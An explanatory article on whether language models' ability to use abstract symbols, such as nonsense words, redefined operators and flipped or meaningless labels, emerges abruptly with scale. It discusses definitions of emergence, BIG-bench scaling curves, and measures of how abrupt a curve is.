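# Emergent understanding of abstract symbols in language models: what changes with scale, and whether the change is real

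## What it means to understand an abstract symbol, and what "emergent" means

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Some large language models can work with abstract symbols, which are signs whose meaning in a task comes from their role or from a stated rule rather than from their usual associations. Examples include made-up words, redefined arithmetic operators, and variables such as A and B. Smaller models often fail where larger ones succeed, and on some tests the scores rise abruptly as models grow. Researchers call such abilities "emergent". They disagree about whether the abrupt rise comes from a change in the models or from the way people score them, and about what happens inside a model that answers correctly.

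In the line "dax wug dax, blick fep ...", the next word is "blick", because the third word of the first group repeats the first. None of these is an ordinary English word, so knowing what words mean or which words usually appear together does not help. If A stands for the first word of a group and B for the second, the pattern is ABA, and "blick" takes the place of A in the new group. If the line began with "dax wug wug" instead, the pattern would be ABB and the next word would be "fep". A model that repeated one of the last two words at random would be right half the time, so a useful test needs many different words and both patterns.

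### Basic terms

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model may treat a common word as one token and split "blick" into two or three. The model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by weighted links, and the weights are its parameters. Training adjusts the parameters on a very large body of text so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*).

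"Scale" means the size of both the model and its training, and no single number measures it. Wei and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla, which has a quarter as many parameters as an earlier model, Gopher, but used a similar amount of compute in training.

Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts. If a text has N tokens, and the model gave probability pₜ to the token that in fact came at position t, then

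L = −(1/N) Σ log pₜ

and lower is better. A probability of one half for the right token adds 0.69 to the sum (using natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. As scale grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve, and researchers call the equations that describe such curves scaling laws. According to Wei and colleagues, the curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. But the loss is an average over every token of ordinary text. Most of those tokens have nothing to do with ABA patterns, so a smooth fall in the loss leaves open how the ability to continue such patterns changes.

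The dax example is a case of in-context learning, in which the model learns a task from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters. Most language models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. Given "dax wug, dax ...", it predicts "wug". It cannot continue "blick fep" this way, because "fep" has not occurred before. A mechanism that continues the ABA pattern must respond to how the words are arranged, regardless of which words they are.

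### What the tests measure

Researchers rarely define what it means for a model to understand a symbol. Instead, they test for behaviours, the most basic of which is applying a rule to arbitrary tokens. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave ABA and ABB problems to Llama3-70B, an open-source model with 70 billion parameters. Each problem showed two complete groups of tokens and an unfinished third, and the model completed 95% of them correctly. Because the tokens were drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, associations among particular tokens cannot produce the answer, so Yang and colleagues regard reliable success as already "strongly suggestive" of some form of symbol processing.

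Another kind of test gives a known sign a new meaning. A prompt may state that "+" now means multiplication and then ask for 3 + 4, where the correct answer is 12. This can be harder than working with made-up words, because the model's training favours 7. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, built the same conflict into ABA and ABB problems. They trained networks on sequences in which some tokens appeared only in role A and others only in role B, and then reversed the roles. After the reversal, a network still answers correctly if it has learned the pattern, but not if it has only learned which tokens belong to each role.

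Tests of variable binding check whether a model keeps track of which value belongs to which name. Given x = 7 and y = 4, it has to answer 3 for x − y and −3 for y − x. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult for neural networks, which represent information as vectors, or lists of numbers. Suppose a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding one vector for each word. Addition ignores order, so "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

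One solution, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, separates fillers (the elements) from roles (the positions they occupy). Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives a table of products, written f ⊗ r, and the whole sentence becomes the sum

f(cats) ⊗ r(subject) + f(chase) ⊗ r(verb) + f(dogs) ⊗ r(object)

which changes if cats and dogs trade places. When the role vectors are linearly independent, a simple linear calculation recovers the filler of each role exactly. In the dax example "blick" is a filler and A is its role.

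### The argument for symbol-processing machinery

Long before large language models, researchers disputed whether neural networks could do any of this. The psychologist Gary Marcus made one of the best-known arguments that such tasks require machinery for processing symbols. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he gives four examples in which a string of digits goes in and the same string comes out: 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000. Given 1111, people answer 1111, but some neural networks answer 1110. That answer also fits the examples, because the last digit was 0 in all of them and the rule could be "copy the first three digits and write 0". Marcus argues that people treat the input as a variable x and apply the rule f(x) = x to whatever value x takes. Such a rule works equally well for familiar and unfamiliar values, whereas a table of memorised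 pairs, however long, works only for the inputs it contains.

Infants seem to generalise in the same way. Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of artificial "sentences". Some infants heard ABA sentences such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and others heard ABB sentences. Every word in the test was new. Infants who had heard ABA sentences looked longer towards the source of the sound for "wo fe fe" than for "wo fe wo", which suggests they had noticed the change of pattern. The ABA problems that Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-70B derive from this experiment.

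Marcus accepted that neural networks can follow such rules. A network with one input unit, one output unit and a connection weight of 1.0 computes f(x) = x for every x, and with a weight of 2.0 it computes f(x) = 2x. Networks that spread a variable over several units may or may not represent such a rule. If one does, Marcus says, it implements the rule rather than eliminating it. He disputed the idea that a network's success would show rules to be unnecessary. In a later essay, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he called the choice between symbol manipulation and neural networks perhaps the most fundamental debate in AI for nearly 70 years.

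Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had made a related argument in 1988. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system guarantees this, because it builds both thoughts from the same parts, but the neural networks of the time did not. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, reviewed these arguments and concluded that people's behaviour is no longer good evidence that human minds run on symbols, because modern networks can do the same things. These networks combine familiar parts in new ways, learn some tasks from a few examples and write new kinds of sentences. In one study, about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared.

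Griffiths and colleagues qualify this claim. They follow the neuroscientist David Marr in distinguishing the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses, so symbolic rules may describe the problem correctly even if the procedure is something else. They also stress that networks show these behaviours only after training on material that symbolic systems produced, such as language, code and mathematics, and they list ways in which networks still fall short of people. They leave open the possibility that networks succeed because they have come to implement a symbolic system.

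Two of the five authors, R. Thomas McCoy and Taylor Webb, have published evidence for that last possibility. McCoy and colleagues replaced the internal vectors of various networks with vectors computed from a filler-and-role formula like the one above, and the networks' outputs stayed largely the same. They conclude that symbolic structure matters for intelligent behaviour because networks learn to use it without having it built in. Webb and his co-authors on the Llama3-70B study found attention heads whose output encodes a token's role in the pattern but little about which token it is. Marcus's question about what a successful network contains is still open, but researchers can now investigate it by examining the network.

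### Senses of "emergent"

The word "emergent" came to this debate from physics, largely through Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, restates the idea: a property of a whole system is emergent if the individual parts do not have it. A piece of gold is shiny, for example, though a single gold atom is not. Mass is not emergent, since the mass of the whole is the sum of the masses of the parts. Sudden change and unpredictability often accompany emergence, but McKenzie leaves them out of the definition because nobody has established that they are necessary or sufficient for a whole to have properties its parts lack. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) treats Anderson's thesis as a reason to expect abrupt reorganisation in large neural networks, but emergence as McKenzie defines it does not have to be abrupt.

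Wei and colleagues also start from Anderson, but they compare large models with small ones rather than a whole with its parts. They call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it. On a graph of performance against scale, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above it. They infer that one cannot predict the ability by extrapolating from smaller models. This is true of extrapolating from the scores themselves, since they are flat before the threshold, but some other measurement of the small models might still predict the rise.

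Later work often defines emergence by its suddenness. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite a survey of about 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with the discontinuous appearance of an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes emergent abilities as ones that "appear suddenly" past a threshold, though it notes that other researchers contest the suddenness. This definition implies nothing about internal mechanisms, as *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) points out. It is also incomplete without a statement of what was measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, includes the series of models, the distribution of test problems and the metric in its definition. By that standard, the claim "ABA completion is emergent" is incomplete until all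 three are specified.

Krakauer and colleagues would use "emergent" much more strictly, only for cases in which a system organises itself so that a new, more compact description can predict what it does without the microscopic detail. Fluid dynamics, a standard example, uses bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass to predict how water flows, and ignores the position of each molecule. In a language model, the counterpart might be an internal variable amounting to "an A comes next", which would predict the output without reference to billions of weights. Test scores alone cannot establish emergence in this sense. Krakauer and colleagues are especially cautious about trained systems, because training tunes every component individually to fit a complex body of text, and apparently spontaneous order may be structure that the text supplied.

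Unlike nearly everyone else here, Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the debates over metrics and thresholds overlook the main issue. He regards an ability such as recognising cats as genuinely emergent, in the same sense as in physics or biology, because it belongs to the whole network and not to any single unit. This is close to Anderson's idea, but it applies equally to small and large networks that recognise cats, so it does not help to explain why one model continues the ABA pattern and another fails to.

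A system can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. Water's density drops abruptly when it boils, but McKenzie denies that liquid and gas differ in kind, because a suitable path of pressures and temperatures leads from one to the other without any jump. Glasses show the reverse, since their new state sets in gradually as the material cools. Krakauer and colleagues mention a computer program that works only once the programmer adds its final loop. Its performance jumps at that point, but nothing has emerged in their sense.

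Their example from neural networks is OthelloGPT. Researchers trained this transformer only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. They called this emergent, but they had not compared models of different sizes, so the 2022 definition does not apply. OthelloGPT may not meet the stricter standard either. A later study described its internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", which is not very compact, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network relies on this model.

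### Three separate claims

A statement such as "symbol understanding emerges with scale" can contain three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. The weakest claim is that a test score jumps as scale increases. A plot of scores against scale can settle this, but only for the models and scoring method used.

The claim that a model's underlying ability jumps is stronger than the claim that its score jumps. Suppose that, as models grow, the probability they give to "blick", the right answer, climbs steadily from 10% to 90%, while the probability of "fep" falls from 90% to 10%. If the test counts only the model's top choice, the score jumps from wrong to right when "blick" overtakes "fep", although nothing in the models changed abruptly. A smooth score can also hide abrupt changes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*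 (2026) supports the view that models acquire many separate skills abruptly but at different times, so their combined effect looks smooth. It also confirms that emergence varies at random between training runs of the same size, so comparing one small model with one large one can be misleading.

The final claim is that large models process symbols abstractly at all. This could be true even if the ability develops gradually, without a jump. Models could also reach the right answers by some other procedure. Li and Webb found a case of this in networks they trained from scratch on ABA and ABB problems with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens. When these networks first reached 95% accuracy, Li and Webb altered their internal activity to swap role A for role B. A network that relied on such roles should then have given the answer for the other pattern, but this happened in only 5% of trials. In networks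 that had learned ten rules instead of two, with the same small vocabulary, it happened in 95%. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of symbol processing when training has covered the same few tokens in the same patterns. Testing a model like Llama3-70B on random tokens from its full vocabulary makes such shortcuts much less likely, but ruling them out still takes experiments on the model's internal activity.

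## Benchmark scores across model sizes: which symbol tasks jumped, which rose steadily and which stayed flat

The claim that test scores jump with scale rests largely on graphs that Wei and colleagues collected in 2022. Most of the graphs that involve symbols come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests ("tasks") for language models. Norelli (2024), who contributed to BIG-bench, reports in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* that it had 450 contributors from 132 institutions. With so many people writing tasks, several tasks tested nearly the same skill in different ways. Comparing them helps show whether a jump in scores comes from the skill or from how a particular task tests it.

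### Drawing a scaling curve

A scaling curve plots models' test scores against their scale. Researchers usually give the same questions to a family of models that share a design but differ in size, and plot one point for each model. The horizontal axis shows training compute on a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold increase, such as from 10²¹ to 10²² operations, covers the same distance. The vertical axis shows the score. Random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question and almost nothing on a test that requires writing out a three-digit number, so "near chance" means different scores on different tests.

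OpenAI's GPT-3 family has eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA family has thirteen, from 2.1 million to 137 billion, and Google's later PaLM family has only three, with 8, 62 and 540 billion. Wei and colleagues found that the curves have much the same shape when plotted against parameters instead of compute, because developers mostly increased the two together. For the BIG-bench curves, each prompt contained two solved examples, so the models had to learn the task in context.

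### The arithmetic jump

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 and LaMDA models score close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then jump at about 2 × 10²² operations for GPT-3, with the 13-billion-parameter model, and at about 10²³ for LaMDA, with the 68-billion-parameter model.

An appendix identifies the task as BIG-bench's "modified arithmetic", which requires working out what an unfamiliar symbol means as well as calculating. In a sample item from MERA, a Russian test suite that reuses the task, the prompt shows five solved lines, including 102 + 435 -> 538 and 700 + 20 -> 721, and ends with 466 + 214 ->. The true sums of those two solved lines are 537 and 720, so the arrow must mean "add one to the result", and the answer is 681. The task uses an arrow because "=" already has a fixed meaning. Answers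 must match exactly to count, and people score 99.9% on MERA's version.

However, the arrow simply means "=" in three of the task's six sets of questions, which serve as controls. A score averaged over all six therefore mixes two skills, calculating and working out what the arrow means. A model that calculated perfectly but always read the arrow as "=" would score 50%, while one that noticed the arrow adds one but could not calculate would score 0%. So a jump from near zero shows mainly that the larger models had learned to calculate. Only separate scores for the "plus one" sets would show whether they had also learned what the arrow meant.

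The model size at which scores jump also depends on how hard the sums are. For ordinary addition and subtraction, Wei and colleagues put GPT-3's jump at 13 billion parameters with three-digit numbers and at 175 billion with four- and five-digit numbers. Scores on BIG-bench's plain "arithmetic" task jumped at only 1 billion, so early that Wei and colleagues listed the task under "Other". They classed several versions of "simple arithmetic" as rising smoothly and "multistep arithmetic" as flat. These tasks need much the same operations, yet they received four different labels. A task's label seems to depend at least partly on how hard its questions were for the range of models available in 2022.

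### How 210 tasks divided

Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by how scores changed with scale. Their definition of emergence requires a flat stretch near chance, but they worried that any numerical cut-off for "near chance" would be subjective, so two of them judged the curves by eye and labelled a task emergent only when both were confident. Their published lists contain 67 emergent tasks, just under a third of the total, of which 25 emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 with PaLM. Scores rose smoothly on another 58 tasks, and no model beat chance on 45. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, for instance because scores fell with scale or the test had too few questions.

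Tasks that involve symbols appear in every group. Besides modified arithmetic, the tasks that emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA include word unscrambling, where the model recovers a word from its jumbled letters, and logical deduction, where it works out the order of several objects from clues. "Emoji movie", where the model names the film that a row of emojis describes, emerged with PaLM. Scores rose smoothly on tasks including "operators", "nonsense words grammar" (guessing the grammatical role of new words), translation to or from an invented language, and "unnatural in-context learning" (picking up odd, made-up rules from examples). Scores on "symbol interpretation" stayed flat.

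The operators task comes close to a pure test of whether a model can use an arbitrary sign. According to Google's list of BIG-bench tasks, the model must apply a mathematical operator defined in ordinary language. An item might define a # b as twice the sum of a and b and ask for 3 # 4, which is 14. Nothing the model has learned about "#" elsewhere will help. The task requires some arithmetic, but scores on it rose steadily with model size.

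Norelli gives the scores of the three PaLM models, with five solved examples in the prompt, on a subset of 24 tasks that people also took. Five of these tasks are relevant here.

| Task | What the model has to do | Label from Wei and colleagues | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Apply a newly defined operation | Smooth | 23.8 | 45.2 | 59.0 | 45.6 |
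| Invented-language translation | Infer words and grammar from a few examples | Smooth | 40.1 | 52.1 | 66.3 | 21.6 |
| Logical deduction | Put objects in order from clues | Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 24.4 | 31.2 | 43.3 | 40.1 |
| Emoji movie | Name the film that emojis describe | Emergent with PaLM | 25.0 | 55.0 | 91.0 | 92.6 |
| Symbol interpretation | Find a sentence that fits two rows of shapes | Flat | 19.0 | 19.9 | 21.9 | 36.8 |

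Between the smallest and largest PaLM models, scores rose 35 points on the operators task and 19 points on logical deduction. A task counts as emergent only if its scores stay flat near chance across the smaller models before rising, so logical deduction qualifies and operators does not, despite its larger gain.

In the symbol interpretation task, which Norelli helped design, the prompt begins with a key that defines several emojis as items such as a red circle, a blue square, a yellow square or an empty space. It then shows two rows of six emojis each, and the model has to choose, from five sentences, the one that is true of both rows. Suppose the first row contains a red square, a yellow square, a blue circle and three empty spaces, and the second contains two yellow squares, a red triangle and three empty spaces. "There are at most two yellow squares" is true of both rows, while "there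 is exactly one yellow square" is true only of the first.

The designers made four variants of the task with different keys to see how much worse models would do when the meanings became arbitrary. One gives the shapes arbitrary names, so the red square becomes an "X Y". Another writes the names backwards ("der erauqs"), and a third attaches familiar names to unrelated emojis. The fourth, which the designers considered the hardest, gives the shapes the wrong names, so the model has to override what an emoji normally means.

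Every model tested scored about 20%, the chance level, even on the plain version with the natural key, where the signs had their usual meanings. People averaged 36%, and the best of them got everything right. The models failed even without arbitrary signs, so these scores don't show that arbitrary signs were the obstacle. Counting the shapes or handling phrases such as "at most" may already have been too hard.

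A flat curve can also turn upwards at larger model sizes. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM later rose above chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change to either.

Most of the BIG-bench tasks that deal most directly with arbitrary symbols did not show the jump. Scores on tasks with new operators, new words, an invented language and unnatural rules all followed smooth curves. Modified arithmetic is the main exception, and its jump may reflect skill at calculation more than understanding of the arrow. Several tasks that did jump depend on ordinary associations, since naming a film from fish emoji requires knowing films about fish, and unscrambling a word requires knowing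 the word. Wei and colleagues compared the keywords that contributors had attached to their tasks and found no clear trend overall, although analogical reasoning had one of the highest shares of emergent tasks, and arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares. The keywords are a rough guide, since even emoji movie has the keyword "analogical reasoning".

Even similar tasks could receive different labels. In invented-language translation, a model must work out the words and rules of an unknown language from a few examples. "Linguistics puzzles" requires much the same thing, in the style of the Rosetta Stone. Translation rose smoothly, but linguistics puzzles emerged with PaLM, so it is hard to attribute a jump to a type of reasoning. The tasks may differ in difficulty or in scoring, and a model can improve while its score stays flat. Wei and colleagues found that cross-entropy loss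 on six emergent tasks was already improving while the scores were still near chance.

### Measuring how abrupt a curve is

BIG-bench came with two measures that describe the shape of a curve without relying on anyone's eye. "Linearity" is high when scores improve reliably with scale, and "breakthroughness" is high when they improve suddenly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate the formulas. Arrange the models from smallest to largest and call their scores y₁, y₂, ..., yₙ. Both measures start from the overall improvement

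I = sign(position of the highest score − position of the lowest score) × (highest score − lowest score)

which is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest score does. They then divide I by the size of a typical step from one model to the next:

linearity = I / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

The two measures differ only in that linearity uses the mean of the squared steps and breakthroughness uses the median. One very large step raises the mean a great deal but barely changes the median, so linearity is low and breakthroughness is high when nearly all of the improvement comes in a single step.

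Three made-up curves, each for seven models, show how this works. All of them begin at 0 and end at 60.

| Curve | Scores from smallest to largest model | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Jump | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 59, 60 | 2.7 | 60 |
| Jump after a noisy start | 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 58, 60 | 2.5 | 20 |

In the steady curve, every step is 10 points, so the mean and median squared steps are equal and both measures are 60/10, or 6. In the jump curve, five steps are 1 point and one is 55. The median squared step is 1, so breakthroughness rises to 60. The mean squared step is 505, whose square root is about 22.5, so linearity falls to about 2.7.

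The noisy curve has nearly the same jump, but its breakthroughness is a third as high because the small models' scores vary by 3 points. If the small models all scored exactly 0, the median step could be 0, and breakthroughness would have no finite value. The measure is very sensitive to small differences among models that all fail, and on a short test those differences are mostly luck.

Neither formula uses the actual scale of the models, only their order, so a doubling of compute and a tenfold increase both count as one step. The measures also need more than a few models. Three models, as in the PaLM family, give only two steps, and the median of two numbers is the same as their mean. Linearity and breakthroughness are then equal whatever the scores are, so comparing them cannot distinguish a jump from a steady rise.

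### Few models, different training and short tests

The spacing of the models alone can make a smooth trend look abrupt. GPT-3's largest model took nearly 14 times as much compute to train as the next largest. If a score rose evenly with the logarithm of compute, 36% of its total rise across the eight models would come in that last step, which would look like a late surge in a list of scores. Spacing is less likely to explain the arithmetic jump at 13 billion parameters, since that model used only about twice the compute of the 6.7-billion-parameter model before it.

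LaMDA's arithmetic jump occurs across a wider gap between models. The last model before the jump has 29 billion parameters, and the next one took about five times as much compute to train. Google trained the larger model on 292 billion tokens of text and the smaller one on 132 billion, so model size and the amount of text increased together. The jump also came at different amounts of compute in the two families. LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model used almost exactly as much compute as GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model, 2.3 × 10²² operations, but only the GPT-3 model's score had jumped.

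On 14 BIG-bench tasks, including emoji movie and linguistics puzzles, PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model scored above chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, with 175 and 137 billion parameters, stayed near it. That PaLM model also used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training text, with more code and more languages, and that design features such as splitting numbers into single digits may have helped. They did not test these explanations because training such large models repeatedly would cost too much. The label "emergent with PaLM" often marks a change of model family rather than growth within one. In the table above, emoji movie scores are flat across the earlier families but rise almost steadily as PaLM grows, by 30 points and then by 36.

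Some of the tests were also very short. TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets lists 164 examples for invented-language translation, 50 for "common morpheme" (finding the meaning of a word part that several words share) and 34 for "auto debugging" (answering questions about the state of a running program). Wei and colleagues counted common morpheme as emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and auto debugging as emergent with PaLM. In Norelli's table, the smallest PaLM model scored 14.7% on auto debugging and the two larger ones both scored 38.2%. That is 5 and 13 right answers out of 34, a difference of eight questions. On a test of 50 questions with four options each, guessing would score below 13% or above 37% about one time in twenty. Modified arithmetic has thousands of questions, so it does not have this problem.

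Chance affects training as well as testing, because a network's parameters start at random values and the training examples arrive in random order. The curves above show one training run at each size. To study what single runs miss, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. They trained 250 networks at each size and drew scaling curves in the usual way, using one network per size. Some curves jumped, and others were almost straight.

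The reason was that networks of the same size tended to fall into two clusters, those that could handle the longer sequences and those that could not. A curve jumps when one point comes from the failing cluster and the next from the successful one. In their addition task, the share of successful networks grew gradually with size over most of the range. They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last layers to random values 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture of 90% news and 10% multiple-choice questions. Some of the retrained models learned to answer in the required format, and others scored near zero. With one run per size, nobody can rule out that the jumps in GPT-3 or LaMDA were accidents of a single run, though these results don't show that they were.

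*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) helps with at least the spacing problem by following models throughout their training, which gives more points per curve than a handful of finished models. It compares 12 BIG-bench tasks with a linear pattern and 6 with a breakthrough pattern. The linear tasks improved gradually, while the breakthrough tasks improved steeply once the models had become good enough at predicting ordinary text. This contrast is partly due to the study choosing tasks for their patterns, but it remained when progress was measured on a finer scale.

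### Symbol tasks in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 researchers selected 23 BIG-bench tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater and called them BIG-Bench Hard. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that each task also had to have more than 100 examples and be scored by exact match or multiple choice. The tasks include logical deduction and "formal fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. Wei and colleagues list formal fallacies among the tasks on which no model had beaten chance. By 2025 the best models had near-perfect scores on many of the 23 tasks, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them.

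Its successor, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), replaces each task with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The new arithmetic task uses many invented operators. In one example, a >< b equals a − b if the product of a and b is positive, and a + b otherwise. Some operators are defined using other new ones, and the task also strings operators together, so that 4 * + 5 means (4 * 5) + 5, or 25. Models often interpreted the definitions correctly but made mistakes in working through the steps. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, correctly explained the rule for strings of operators but misapplied it to 1 * >< − 6. It treated the minus sign as part of the number and so left out the final subtraction. Under the definition above, the correct answer is −6, and o3-mini's method gives 0.

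*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* reports that in early 2025 the best general-purpose model averaged 23.9% across its tasks, and the best reasoning model, a type trained to work through problems at length before answering, averaged 54.2%. Using the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if a model does badly on even a few tasks, the scores were 9.8% and 44.8%. By May 2026, Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has less than a fifth as many parameters as GPT-3, led LLM Stats' tracker for the benchmark with 74.4%. LLM Stats does not say which average it uses, and it lists only nine models, so others may have done better.

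Size still matters among models of the same generation. On the same page, the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scores 64.8%, and the much smaller E4B version scores 33.1%. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that many smaller models are still near chance on this benchmark. One model of about 7 billion parameters did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer to each task. Extra training on computer-generated reasoning problems raised its score by about 27% in relative terms, to 14.29%. All these models are large by 2020 standards, so the range of sizes at which models fail has shifted upward as the tests have become harder. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern more widely, with models mastering within months tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years.

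Newer tests try to separate the difficulty of an unfamiliar symbol from the difficulty of the problem around it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) applies the invented-language idea to one class of words at a time, asking models to write in English with, for example, only the nouns, verbs or function words replaced by new ones. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) gives logical operators unfamiliar names, defines each one with a truth table, and asks the model to evaluate chains of up to ten steps. For instance, "A BLIF B" is true only when A is true and B is false. If A is true, B is false and C is true, then (A BLIF B) BLIF C is false, because the bracket and C are both true.

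With chains of five steps, Llama 3.1 70B did 11 percentage points worse on the new operators than on familiar ones. The gap was mostly on the more complicated operators, which suggests that the new names were not the only cause. To isolate the effect of a name, the test also includes ZENT, which is the ordinary "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two statements is true) under a new name. A model that works from the definition should do equally well on ZENT and "exclusive or".

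The strongest models could already do much harder work with mathematical symbols before either of these tests appeared. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and wrote full proofs.

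## Tests with swapped and meaningless labels

A benchmark score usually mixes several skills, as it did on modified arithmetic. Researchers can separate them by taking a task that models already do well and changing only what the symbols in the prompt mean. Suppose a model can sort film reviews into "positive" and "negative" but fails when "negative" stands for praise. The reviews are no harder, so the model probably fails because of the new meaning.

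### Flipped labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues ran this test on 18 models. They used seven classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, spotting duplicate questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt normally contained 16 solved examples per label and ended with an unsolved one. The table shows three versions of a sentiment prompt, with made-up reviews and only two solved examples. The last row gives the answer that fits the examples.

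| Line of the prompt | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: A warm and funny film. Output: | positive | negative | bar |
| Input: Two hours of boredom. Output: | negative | positive | foo |
| Input: I would gladly watch it again. Output: | *positive* | *negative* | *bar* |

The team tested models from five families. It used four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and all three PaLM models. Flan-PaLM is the same three PaLM models after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. The other two families were InstructGPT and Codex. OpenAI had not published their sizes, so the team assumed their order by size.

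In the flipped condition, the team took the six tasks with two labels and reversed anywhere from none to all of the labels in the examples, but left the answer key unchanged. When all the labels were flipped, answers that followed the examples counted as wrong, so a model that followed them perfectly would score 0%.

The small models' scores barely moved as the share of flipped labels grew, and often stayed above chance even when every label was flipped. The score of text-davinci-002, the last of the InstructGPT models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. PaLM scores fell as low as 31%. GPT-3 scores fell to about 50% but not clearly below it, even at 175 billion parameters.

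A little algebra shows why it matters that a score falls below 50%. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of the questions right with ordinary labels. With every label flipped, suppose it reverses its usual answer on a share *q* of the questions and keeps it on the rest. Then

accuracy = (1 − q)a + q(1 − a)

If q is 0, accuracy stays at a. If q is 1, accuracy is 1 − a, so a model that normally scores 80% would score 20%. For text-davinci-002, the two scores give a q of about 84%.

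At q = ½ the formula gives 50% whatever a is, and random guessing also gives 50%. GPT-3's result could therefore mean that the flipped examples led it to guess at random, or that it followed them half the time. A score far below 50% is less ambiguous, because to be wrong that reliably a model has to recognise that a review is favourable and then give the label that the examples attach to favourable reviews.

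*Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) presents a mathematical analysis in which larger models are more easily affected by noise in the examples than smaller ones. Random noise alone would pull accuracy towards 50%, so it does not explain why text-davinci-002 fell far below that. But a model that gives its examples more weight will more readily follow labels that are consistently flipped, and will also lose more accuracy when the examples contain mistakes. Some of what scale adds may be sensitivity to the prompt, which is useful or harmful depending on what the prompt contains.

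Jerry Wei and colleagues call the ability to override a label's usual meaning emergent because only large models showed it, but the evidence on size is weaker than that suggests. They counted the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as a "small" model because it behaved like the small ones, so the link between size and behaviour is partly circular. The PaLM models give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in size, but there are only three of them. As with "blick" and "fep", counting only a model's top choice can also make a gradual shift look sudden.

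### Unrelated labels

When "foo" stands for negative and "bar" for positive, the labels have no usual meaning that could help a model or that it would have to override. Large models lost little accuracy when these labels replaced the usual ones, while small models lost much more. Large models also gained more from extra examples.

Models do not seem to become able to use arbitrary labels at any single size, since the size at which they first succeeded varied from task to task. On deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. On recognising hate speech, its score had already risen sharply at 62 billion. On four of the seven tasks, including sentiment and sorting questions by type, even small models could beat chance with a few examples. The labels were equally meaningless in all the tasks, so the differences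 probably come from how hard it is to tell the two kinds of text apart.

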